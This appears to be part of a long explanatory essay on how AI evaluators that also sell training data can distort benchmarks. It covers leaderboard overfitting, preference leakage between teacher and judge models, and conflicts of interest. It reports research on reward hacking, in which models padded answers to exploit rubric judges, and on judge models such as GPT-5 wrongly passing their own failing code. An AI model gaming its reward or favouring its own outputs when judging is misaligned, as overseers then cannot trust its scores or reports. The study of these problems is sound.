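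Suppose the retrained customer-service model gained 40 tasks and lost 15. The Ladder would publish the 12.5-point rise because it exceeds the margin of 3.6 points. If the next version gained 13 tasks and lost 10, the 1.5-point rise would fall short of a 2.4-point margin. The developer would see the earlier score of 145 again, and so couldn't keep a change that had only been lucky. The Ladder's worst-case error grows as the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of rounds and n is the number of tasks. Going from 10 rounds to 1,000 multiplies that error by about 1.4, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error would grow by a factor of 10.

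On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the organisers' own method, so it changes the ranking little when nobody is overfitting. It works less well when contestants have several accounts, because the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

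Neither method helps when an evaluator publishes only cautious scores but also sells conversations based on the individual failures. Both methods guarantee only that the score will be close to what the model would get on new items from the same source. They therefore can't show the effect of training data made the same way as the test, and neither can twins of the test items.

### Why reuse did little harm on Kaggle and ImageNet

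Reusing a test has often done far less damage in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, the largest competition website. Kaggle divides each test into a public part, whose scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part that decides the winner. Contestants who overfitted to the public part should do worse on the private part. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions (35,247) had almost identical public and private scores. Even among its top tenth of submissions, the difference was typically under one point.

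Three of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had large gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the test at random. Another had only 90 public items. The third had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from just seven people.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared models for almost a decade. They took photographs from the same website and period and gave the same instructions to the same kind of paid workers. Every model did worse on the new test, usually by 11 to 14 points. The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. Overfitting to the old photographs should have made the newest models lose the most, since the most tuning had gone into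 them. They concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by selecting the easiest ones.

These studies suggest that an evaluator needn't worry much about a developer who retests often but sees only total scores on a large test. They are less reassuring when a supplier makes data to order, because an evaluator's staff can read every failed item and commission material about it. Kaggle contestants could see the questions but not which of their answers were wrong. Private tests of expert work also tend to have only a few hundred items, while the four busiest contests had between about 3,000 and 530,000 public items. The contest with seven people may be the best comparison. Mercor built the 480 tasks of APEX-Agents from 33 imagined projects, so the tasks may contain much less independent information than their number suggests.

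The two studies also could not detect the effect of learning a test's recipe, because the public and private parts of a Kaggle test come from the same source, and Recht and colleagues copied the original recipe as closely as they could. This doesn't matter on Kaggle, where the only aim is to predict data from that source, but a developer that buys same-recipe data usually wants a model that does well elsewhere.

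### Splitting a gain with three tests

An evaluator can estimate how much of a gain carries over to other tests by testing the model on three of them before and after training. In this invented example, each test has 200 items.

| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic set, which guided the training data | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Sealed set, made by the same recipe | 40 | 62 | 22 |
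| Another maker's test of the same skill | 41 | 49 | 8 |

The model gained 8 points more on the diagnostic set than on the sealed set. The two sets differ only in that the diagnostic set was used to design the training data, so those 8 points are specific to its items. The gain on the sealed set was 14 points larger than the gain on the other maker's test. Those 14 points depend on the recipe the two sets share, which could mean its templates, sources or graders' preferences. The remaining 8 points appear on all three tests and are the best evidence of a broader improvement.

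This subtraction depends on three assumptions. The evaluator must have divided one pool of items at random into the diagnostic and sealed sets before looking at any results. A sealed set written later might be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were. Nobody can have used the sealed set or the other maker's test to choose the data or pick the final version of the model. A point on the other maker's test must also represent about as much improvement as a point on the first. If that test were much harder, or mostly covered things the training never addressed, a large, real improvement might raise the score by only 8 points. Anyone doing the subtraction would then wrongly attribute the rest to the recipe.

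The evaluator also has to allow for chance. If training changes the result on about a third of the items in each test, each gain has a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between two gains has one of just over 5. The 95% ranges are wide:

| Part of the gain | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the items | 8 | −2 to 18 |
| Specific to the recipe | 14 | 3 to 25 |
| Broader | 8 | 0 to 16 |

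The evaluator can be fairly confident that some of the gain depends on the recipe, but the part specific to the test items could be zero. Narrowing the range for the item-specific part to 4 points either side would take about 1,300 items in each private set. The ranges also don't account for random variation between training runs. If the evaluator had scored only the skills where the model first looked weakest, regression to the mean would also inflate the gain.

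Even the broader 8 points may have little to do with the purchase. To find out, the developer needs to run an ablation, training a control copy of the model on ordinary data instead. Suppose the control gains 6 points on all three tests. The purchased data then accounts for gains of 24, 16 and 2 points. The parts specific to the items and the recipe are still 8 and 14 points, but the broader part shrinks from 8 to 2. A seller could truthfully report that the score rose 30 points after training on its data, even though the data gave the buyer almost nothing useful outside the test.

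### What training on Arena's data did

Developers with models on Arena receive the questions that visitors ask those models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how much this data could help. The researchers trained three copies of a small model from the developer Cohere for the same number of steps. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mixture, and general instruction data made up the rest. The copy trained without Arena data served as the control.

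They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions selected from Arena's traffic, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

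The win rate more than doubled on a test from the same source as the training data, while the score on an unrelated test fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test of 500 items judged by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could make the same gain on its live leaderboard, where people vote on new questions. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, because ArenaHard scores don't necessarily predict the live ranking of a model trained specifically on Arena data, even though the two have a correlation of 98.6% across models. But the live questions offer less protection than the reply implies, because some are repeats. Among the questions Cohere received, 7.3% of those from December 2024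 appeared again word for word the next month.

MMLU is a poor choice for the second test because a model can become much better at answering open-ended questions without knowing any more facts. A flat MMLU score therefore doesn't show that the improvement was limited to Arena. Another maker's test of open-ended conversation would have been more informative. The experiment does show that training on data from a test's own source can greatly raise a model's score on that test, which a developer shouldn't mistake for general improvement.

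Singh and colleagues also found that developers could test many private versions of a model on Arena and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Part of the benefit is luck. When the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names, it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error overlap, as Arena pointed out, but a developer who can choose which score to publish will still choose the higher one.

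Arena and its critics disagree about how much choosing the best of many versions raises a score. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, it added as much as 100 points. Arena answered that this figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. In its first reply, Arena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this ignored developers trying dozens of versions and hiding all but the one they release.

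A fixed private test gets no new votes that could correct a lucky score. If a developer trains ten equally good versions of a model on purchased data and keeps the one that scores highest on 200 items, that score will be up to about 5 points too high on average. The excess is smaller if the versions tend to fail the same items.

### Giving every model the same practice

A control model shows what a purchase did for one developer, but it doesn't help someone reading a leaderboard where only some developers have bought such data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied a similar problem with public tests. It defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. This includes practice on similar questions, but not on the test questions themselves.

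"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 models and found that those from after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing, by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. It then trained every model on the same additional data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to half a point on both tests. Apparently the newer models had led mainly because their developers had already trained them on this kind of data.

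To check this explanation, the researchers recreated the gap by training copies of the larger old models on the practice questions. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers gave both groups further practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Another experiment suggests that memorised questions were not the main cause. Newer models had no clear lead on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, in their usual format, where the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models moved well ahead because they had become better at that format.

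An evaluator could use this method to check its own ranking. If developer A bought same-recipe data and developer B didn't, the evaluator could train both models on the same large set of practice tasks and compare them again. If A's lead disappeared, the purchase probably explained it. But the evaluator would need permission to train both models, which the developer of a commercial model might refuse. The new comparison also wouldn't show which model works better now, which is what a company choosing one today wants to know. A's model may really be better at the task, even if B's could catch up with a week of practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat such practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and not as misconduct.

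### Whether secrecy keeps a test useful

A test can also stop being useful because the best models all get about the same score, which is called saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language model tests. Private tests were about as saturated as public ones. Older tests tended to be more saturated, but tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

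That finding is often relevant to people who pay for secrecy, but the evidence is thin. Only four of the 60 tests were private, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The result also depends on how the researchers measured saturation. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best models, divided it by its standard error to get R, and calculated:

saturation = exp(−R²)

A saturation index near 1 means the leading models are practically tied. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items when calculating the standard error, so a test with 400 items counts as if it had 20. Suppose the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 85%. The index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation, but with the ordinary standard error it would be 0.01. When they used the full number of items instead, only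 18% of the tests stayed in the same category, although the tests' order changed much less. The formula also gives larger tests lower saturation for the same gap in scores, so the reported benefit of size comes partly from the formula itself.

Five models may all score 95% because they have mastered the task, so saturation isn't evidence of overfitting. Akhtar and colleagues consider such mastery a good outcome if the test is valid. The study does support a modest warning that secrecy alone may not keep a test useful for long. Developers can learn what scores well on a private test from repeated scores, and they can learn it much faster if the evaluator sells them examples.

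### What developers learn from random tests

In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues model this kind of learning mathematically. An evaluator wants developers to build models that are good at everything society needs, but knows only some of the relevant tasks, each of which can be a whole type of problem, such as handling refunds. If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, a developer has no reason to train for anything else. But if it draws tasks at random from a secret list, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

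The advantage wears off with repeated testing. Suppose there are N possible tasks and the evaluator reveals k of them in each round. After t rounds, the developer has seen m = kt tasks, and the upper limit on the loss from narrow training grows in proportion to:

m / (m + N)

With 400 possible tasks, ten rounds of 8 tasks bring this fraction to 17%, and ten rounds of 32 bring it to 44%. Using fewer tasks per round reveals less but makes each score noisier, because the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tasks.

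New items from the same mixture don't solve the problem, because the developer is learning the mixture itself. In the model, the evaluator has to keep finding and adding neglected kinds of task, perhaps by following up user complaints. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The loss kept growing without such corrections, but rose at first and then fell when they were made.

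The theory assumes that developers have sensible beliefs about what might be on the test and can adjust their training to match. It also assumes that the evaluator acts in society's interest and sells nothing. An evaluator with a data business could reveal in one delivery what a developer would otherwise need many rounds to work out. If half of the training conversations are about missing order numbers, the buyer can guess what the test emphasises. Drawing the next test at random from the same tasks would then do little to encourage broad training.

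### When a narrow gain is worth buying

Some buyers need only a narrow improvement. Suppose an insurer wants a model to process one type of claim, and the evaluator builds its tests from a random sample of the insurer's recent claims. The 14 points that depend on the recipe are then worth paying for, because the recipe matches the insurer's work. The insurer has little reason to care that the model improved by only 8 points on another maker's test. It should still ignore the 8 points specific to the diagnostic items, since it will never process those exact claims again, so the sealed score of 62 is a better forecast of performance on new claims than the diagnostic score of 70.

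The same 14 points are much less useful to a company that sells a general assistant, or to anyone who reads the evaluator's leaderboard to choose a model for other work. The gain on the other maker's test is a better guide for them. The developer and the insurer might both be satisfied with a purchase that makes the public ranking less informative for everyone else.

The insurer can check whether the new model handles its claims better by running the old and new models on claims that arrive after the training ends. Its own staff, rather than the evaluator's experts, should grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the new model has learned to write explanations those experts prefer but doesn't decide more claims correctly, they would give it higher marks on the new claims too.

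## When the same experts write the training data and grade the test

Suppose an evaluator's experts think a good reply to a customer apologises first, asks for the missing order number and then explains what will happen next. They write the training conversations that way, and the model learns this style along with the skill. When the same experts later grade replies on the private test, they give this model a higher mark than a rival that asks only "What's your order number?", although either reply would get the customer a refund. The model scores higher because the experts graded it against the same idea of a good answer that they had taught it, even though nobody leaked a test item or tried to help a client.

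### Why firms reuse their experts

A firm could hire one group of experts to write training data and another to grade, but it may struggle to find enough of them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that very few people can write test items hard enough to be useful. They express how well an item separates the best models as:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z (from 0 to 1) is how far developers have already seen the item or trained for it. The function φ is largest when difficulty matches ability, because an item that every model passes, or every model fails, can't distinguish between them. As models improve, old items become less useful and somebody has to write harder ones. That person needs to know the profession, judge cases that no rule settles, understand where AI models go wrong and know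 how to design a test. Esposito and Zhang call people with all these skills the "evaluative 1%", and say that ten thousand less expert people couldn't replace a hundred of them.

The evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who did AI training and evaluation work through the company micro1. On average, they earned 15–25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35–50% more. Among people with similar credentials and experience in the same field, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

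Esposito is chief economist at micro1, which recruits and supplies these professionals and gains if buyers believe they are scarce. The pay gap is consistent with scarcity, but the "1%" is a label, not an estimate from the data. The weaker claim, that good test writers are expensive and slow to find, is easier to accept and is enough to explain why a firm would reuse its test writers for training data.

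### Bansal and Maini's experiment

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, simulated two firms, Alpha and Beta, that each sell training data and run a leaderboard. They assumed that both firms act in good faith and give customers no questions, templates or answer styles from their tests. Language models stood in for the experts: OpenAI's GPT-4o for Alpha and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Beta. The two had almost the same rating on Arena at the time, so Bansal and Maini treated them as equally competent. The experiment had four steps:

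1. GPT-4o and Claude each answered the same 10,000 instructions.
2. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of Mistral, a small open model, on each set of answers. Model A learned from GPT-4o and model B from Claude.
3. Both models answered 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a public test made up of general requests.
4. GPT-4o and Claude each compared the two answers to every prompt and picked the better one.

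Bansal and Maini then turned the votes into simulated ratings of the kind used in chess and on Arena.

| Judge | Votes for A | Votes for B | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 1003 | 996 |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 959 | 1040 |

Model A leads by 7 points on Alpha's leaderboard and trails by 81 on Beta's. Bansal and Maini point out that people publicly celebrate leads of 5 to 20 points on Arena. They recommend that evaluators disclose their business ties and that different organisations do the training and the testing. They say they had not seen this effect in Scale's actual rankings.

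### What the votes can't show

The two judges clearly disagree. With about 800 votes each, luck in the choice of prompts would rarely move their preferences more than 5 points apart, and the gap is 11.6 points. But Bansal and Maini also calculate a "self-bias" for each judge. They take the extra votes a model got from its own teacher and divide them by all the votes it got from both judges:

GPT-4o: (407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 93 / 721 = 12.9%

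Claude: (489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 93 / 885 = 10.5%

They suggest the difference between these figures may reflect differences in how the judges evaluate or how much they favour their own outputs. But the numerator is 93 in both cases because each judge cast 803 votes. If GPT-4o gave model A 93 more votes than Claude did, Claude must have given model B 93 more than GPT-4o did. The percentages differ only because model B got more votes overall, so they can't show that either judge is more biased.

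The experiment can't show which judge departs from a neutral standard either. That would take a third set of graders with no connection to either teacher. Depending on how they voted, the same 93 votes could mean quite different things:

| Share of prompts on which neutral graders prefer A | GPT-4o's lean towards A | Claude's lean towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0 points | 12 points |
| 45% | 6 points | 6 points |
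| 39% | 12 points | 0 points |

GPT-4o's nearly even votes and the two teachers' similar ratings don't establish that the top row is correct. Equally good teachers can produce students of different quality. If model B really was better, Claude judged it correctly and GPT-4o overrated its own student.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a model can look biased toward its own family when that family's answers are better. Models from four families judged one another's answers 9,312 times. When the team compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked heavily biased (16 points) and Yi looked unbiased (−0.4 points), but Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The team then compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. For both Qwen and Yi, same-family judges supported the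 answers 7.6 points more than other judges did. This gap was between 3.4 and 8.4 points for all four families, and adding human verdicts on a subset of the answers hardly changed the estimate.

Their experiment also suggests checking whether answer order affects the result. In 55.4% of pairs, the judge's choice changed when the team showed the same two answers in the opposite order. Bansal and Maini don't say how they ordered the answers. If model A's answer always came first, part of the 93-vote gap could come from GPT-4o having a stronger bias toward the first answer than Claude.

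### Preference leakage between models

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment of the same kind in *Preference Leakage*. Preference leakage means that a judge gives a model inflated scores because the judge, or a closely related model, wrote that model's training data. Three models each answered 30,000 prompts. The team trained two small models on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the trained models against each other on ArenaHard and AlpacaEval.

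Their "preference leakage score" works out to the average of the two self-bias percentages that Bansal and Maini calculate, so the results are comparable. Bansal and Maini's figure would be 11.7%. Averaged over both tests, the scores were:

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral 7B as student | Qwen 2.5 14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
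| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the two students were equally popular overall, a score of 23.6% would mean that each judge preferred its own student to the other judge's 62% of the time, which could easily reverse a ranking. But the effect nearly vanished between GPT-4o and Llama. Either those two judges were fair to each other's students, or their tastes are so similar that neither student had an advantage. The score doesn't show which, for the same reason that 93 votes couldn't.

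The effect depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when other models from the same series judged, and to 2.8% with older related models. Training on worked examples produced the full 23.6%, while training on preference data produced 5.2%. A firm that sells written answers therefore seems more likely to pass on its style than one that sells preference votes. Mixing in other data reduced the effect roughly in proportion, with no level below which it disappeared.

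The judges did about as well as guessing when the researchers asked them to identify their own students. But a small program trained to identify which of three teachers a student had learned from was right 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. To find out what the traces were, the team had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, removing style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. This supports the explanation in the apology example, that a student can get a more favourable judgement from its teacher through tone and layout without either model recognising the connection.

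Not every study finds that judges favour their own model family or the source of the training data. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5, and had five models judge the answers. No judge met their criterion for either bias. However, both coaches learned from Claude, so the study couldn't test whether a Claude judge would mark down a coach with a different teacher. No dental expert graded the answers, so the study doesn't show whether the judges were right.

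### Whether people do the same

All of these experiments use a single model as both teacher and judge, which exaggerates the overlap at a real firm. A single model applies the same preferences every time, whereas thousands of lawyers in a network disagree with one another, and the person grading an answer may never have met the person who wrote the training data. No one seems to have published the experiment with two firms' human experts, so the best evidence comes from older studies of parts of the problem.

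In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models learn the habits of the people who write their training questions. They trained BERT, an early language model, on three datasets, leaving out all questions by certain groups of writers, then tested it on those questions. On a set of science questions by 84 people, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on randomly chosen questions. In the other two datasets, it fell for only about half of the groups left out. Because the left-out questions might have been harder, the team then moved some questions by each of the most prolific writers into the training data. Accuracy on those writers' remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets, which suggests that the model was learning personal habits. Geva and colleagues advise using different writers for training and test questions.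 Some of the groups had written only about 50 questions, however, and modern models may depend less on such habits.

Graders seem to differ less from one another. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with data from about 40 contractors. Graders who had produced none of that data also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. OpenAI then split its contractors into five groups and trained programs on the choices of four groups to predict those of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data.

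A difference of about 3 points is reassuring, but it measures only individual taste. The contractors worked from the same detailed instructions and asked questions in a shared chat room, and the separate graders came from the same vendors, one of which was Scale. The comparison wouldn't reveal a learned preference shared by everyone at a vendor, such as one for long, carefully structured answers. Shared preferences like this are the main worry when a firm sells training data to the developers whose models it tests.

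### Rubrics that both train and grade

Experts can also pass on their preferences without grading anything themselves. If they write the rubrics for both a supplier's training tasks and its private test, they may reward the same things in both places and overlook the same faults. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score that a judge model gives each answer during training as a sum:

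score = true quality + bias + noise

Training raises the score by whatever means works, so it can increase the bias term as well as quality. An increase in the bias term is usually called "reward hacking". If the test shares the bias, the increase will look like progress on the test.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI project, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to apply the rubrics. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results. With the weak judge, the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, often because the judge had passed an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

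However, a better judge didn't fix the problems with the rubrics. The team asked the panel to compare the original model with the medical model trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about 1 point more complete, but almost 3 points less concise and nearly 1 point less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted material, so adding text was a good way to score higher.

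The team also tested the model on HealthBench, whose rubrics doctors had written independently. The model's score kept rising until the end of training, even though judges working without rubrics again preferred the original model. Like the first test's rubrics, HealthBench's mostly reward answers for what they include. A second test from another maker can miss the same problems as the first because both use the same kind of checklist.

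These results come from small models and one training run per setting, and other models did all the judging. Rubrics written by a supplier's experts might penalise errors more heavily. But the panel's two sets of verdicts differ so much that an evaluator that sells rubrics would be unwise to rely on rubric scores alone.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a way to catch part of the problem. Every 20 training steps, it grades the model with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant gap between the two scores may only mean that one judge is stricter, but if the gap widens, the model is probably learning what earns high scores from the training judge in particular. Because both judges apply the same rubric, this check can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

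### Where taste matters less

Li, Sun and colleagues found the least preference leakage on mathematics, where questions have definite answers, and more on writing and programming. Their judges scored programs by reading the code, not by running it. Running the code against software tests removes the grader's opinion, because a program that solves the task passes whether or not the grader likes its layout.

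A model that grades answers can favor its own even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models to judge whether answers met criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a particular test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. Some of its mistakes may have been harder to spot, but in three of four groups of similarly difficult cases it was still 7 to 15 times as likely to pass its own. The effect was much smaller for written instructions, and only two of the 12 judges clearly showed it. On HealthBench, where criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100. A majority vote among judges from several model families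 reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Even when a program does the checking, somebody has to decide what it checks. The SWE-bench task's automatic tests accepted only a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task's author had chosen. If the same author had also written training tasks, a model trained on them might have learned to guess such names.

In the customer-service test, a program can check whether the refund went to the right order, which covers most of what the shop cares about. A grader's taste matters only in judging the tone of the conversation. A program can also check some facts and sums in a legal memo or a takeover valuation, but the value of that work depends mostly on an expert's judgement. A firm in these fields will find it hardest to recruit a second group of experts, and its test will be weakened most without one.

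## How selling data changes what an evaluator gains from its results

An evaluator paid only for testing earns the same whether a customer-service model completes 120 of 200 test tasks or all of them. Suppose it charges $20,000 for the test and also sells 500 practice conversations for $100,000 (both prices are invented). It now earns $20,000 if the model gets a perfect score, but can earn $120,000 if the results show a clear weakness that training could fix. After the sale, the evaluator benefits from a higher score on the retest, which will help it win the next customer.

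A firm can act on these interests without falsifying a grade, because its staff decide which tasks to write, which skills to cover, which results to announce and when to correct a mistake. When the test is private, hardly anyone outside the firm can check these decisions. Company documents show that several firms could profit from such decisions, and a few people in the industry say that some do. No one seems to have shown publicly, from a firm's own records, that it distorted a test to sell data.

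### Publishing tests that models fail

A low score isn't suspicious in itself. An item that every model passes can't separate good models from better ones, as Esposito and Zhang's formula expresses, so an evaluator with nothing else to sell also looks for tasks that today's models fail. What matters is how it finds them. In his talk on the data market, Cai describes what he calls the dominant recipe among suppliers who have experts invent material:

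1. Hire experts in a field and have them use a chatbot to come up with plausible tasks.
2. Have the experts solve the tasks.
3. Keep the tasks on which the model's answer differs from the experts'.
4. Package those tasks as a hard benchmark that developers should aim for.
5. Sell developers the data to climb that same benchmark.

Cai calls this "Goodhart's law with a profit motive". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being good once people target it.

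Most of the distortion comes from step 3. Suppose the experts write 1,000 tasks, 40 of which have a wrong or ambiguous answer key, and the model solves 90% of the 960 sound ones. It fails the other 96 and all 40 faulty ones. The benchmark then consists of these 136 tasks, so the model scores zero. A reader would conclude that the model can't do the job, even though it solved 90% of the sound tasks. The share of faulty tasks also rises, from 4% of the original set to 29% of the benchmark.

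An evaluator can openly select for failures, as Saban did by keeping only items that at least one leading model had failed. To judge a supplier's benchmark, a reader would need to know how many tasks the experts wrote, what rule decided which ones to keep, and which models' failures the firm used. If the firm doesn't publish this, readers may still be able to detect the selection, because the model used for it should score unusually low on the benchmark compared with models that match it on other tests.

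Cai names no firm or benchmark and gives no count to support the word "dominant". He also ended the talk by announcing a venture that helps companies earn money from records of their real work, the kind of data he recommends over tasks that experts invent. He knows the market well and has a reason to criticize one part of it, so his account is best read as an informed accusation.

A Chinese article carried by Huxiu on 22 November 2026 makes a similar accusation against data companies, which it describes as acting as both referee and cram school. In this account, a company announces a very hard new ranking on which the leading Chinese and foreign models have all failed, except for one partner's model, which does very well. The company gets the low scores by writing graders that accept only one form of a correct answer, leaving instructions ambiguous, or stringing unrelated tasks together.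 Stringing tasks together lowers scores because a model that completes each of ten unrelated tasks 90% of the time will complete all ten only about 35% of the time. The company then sells developers "sprint packs" made from the same source as the test, along with "washed" questions, which presumably means reworded ones.

The critic the article identifies most fully is Jinyan Su, whom it describes as a Cornell PhD and a working post-training researcher. It quotes Su's blog as saying that suppliers create demand where there is none and anxiety where developers don't yet feel any. Su writes that suppliers of course want models to score as low as possible, because otherwise no one would buy their data. Su adds that nearly all the small start-ups sell machine-written data that a person has at most glanced at.

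Much of the rest comes from unnamed people, and the article's account of the scheme identifies no rigged ranking, partner model or buyer of a sprint pack. Some of what it describes can also happen innocently. OpenAI found dozens of tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose graders checked for details missing from the instructions, and those graders came from ordinary software projects. Su and Cai agree about the motive, which makes it more believable that people in the trade commonly see this happen, but neither shows how common it is.

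The combination of evaluation and data products is much easier to document. According to Huxiu (虎嗅), a Chinese data company called UniPat has published two benchmarks: ExpertEval, with 3,213 cases in medicine, finance and law and about 22 grading criteria per case, and SaaS-Bench, with 106 tasks across 23 business applications. Mercor recently opened a research department and describes its agenda as a complete loop from evaluation to data to post-training. None of this shows that either company picks tasks because models fail them.

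### Choosing the skills to test

Developers want their models to do everything a person can do. Yunzhong He of Scale AI points out in the TMTPost interview that someone can therefore construct a benchmark in almost any field and find that models fall short. This lets a supplier choose among many weaknesses to publicise, and it earns more by publicising the ones it can fix. A firm that can call on 5,000 lawyers but no radiologists will probably write a test of legal work.

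An evaluator that sells training data has a reason to test models in the fields its data covers. It would probably choose fields where it has experts even if it sold no data, since it takes lawyers to write a legal test. A firm that chose a test to promote its data may therefore publish the same test as one that didn't. Mercor's APEX tests and its catalogue of practice tasks draw on one network of experts, which fits either explanation. Mercor also estimates, according to 虎嗅, that the leading laboratories have so far obtained only 2–5% of the data they need. The estimate may be right, but Mercor sells such data and benefits if laboratories believe they need more.

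A private list of weaknesses reveals more than the choice of a public test. Suppose an analysis finds ten weaknesses of similar size, and the firm sells data for four of them. It reports five of the ten to the developer, including all four it sells data for. If it had picked the five at random, all four would be included only 2.4% of the time. One such list proves little, because the firm's experts may notice more in the fields they know. A developer would have a better reason to complain if it saw the same pattern across several lists, or if a second firm analysed the same answers and reported a different five.

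Some model failures can be fixed without new data, which leaves a data supplier with nothing to sell. When Li and colleagues' model collapsed on BBH, the fix was to correct a setting in the training software. An outside firm paid for its analysis would be proud to have found this, but a firm paid for reasoning data would lose an order by finding it. Its staff might, in good faith, stop looking once they had an explanation that called for more data.

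### Favouring customers

Bansal and Maini worry that a firm that both sells data to a developer and evaluates its models has a reason to design tests around that developer's strengths. They reproduce a page on which Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it was also ranking their models. That documents the business relationship but not any favouritism, and they say they saw no sign of it in Scale's rankings.

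Favouring a customer in the results at first makes it harder to sell that customer more data, because a developer that has just come top has little reason to buy data to improve its score. Coming last may prompt a developer that has never bought data to get in touch. The evaluator would profit most if developers scored low before buying and high afterwards, but an honest test would show the same pattern if the data worked.

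Someone with the right records could look for favouritism by comparing each developer's score on the evaluator's test with its scores elsewhere:

score here = a + b × (average score on other tests) + c × (1 for customers, 0 for others)

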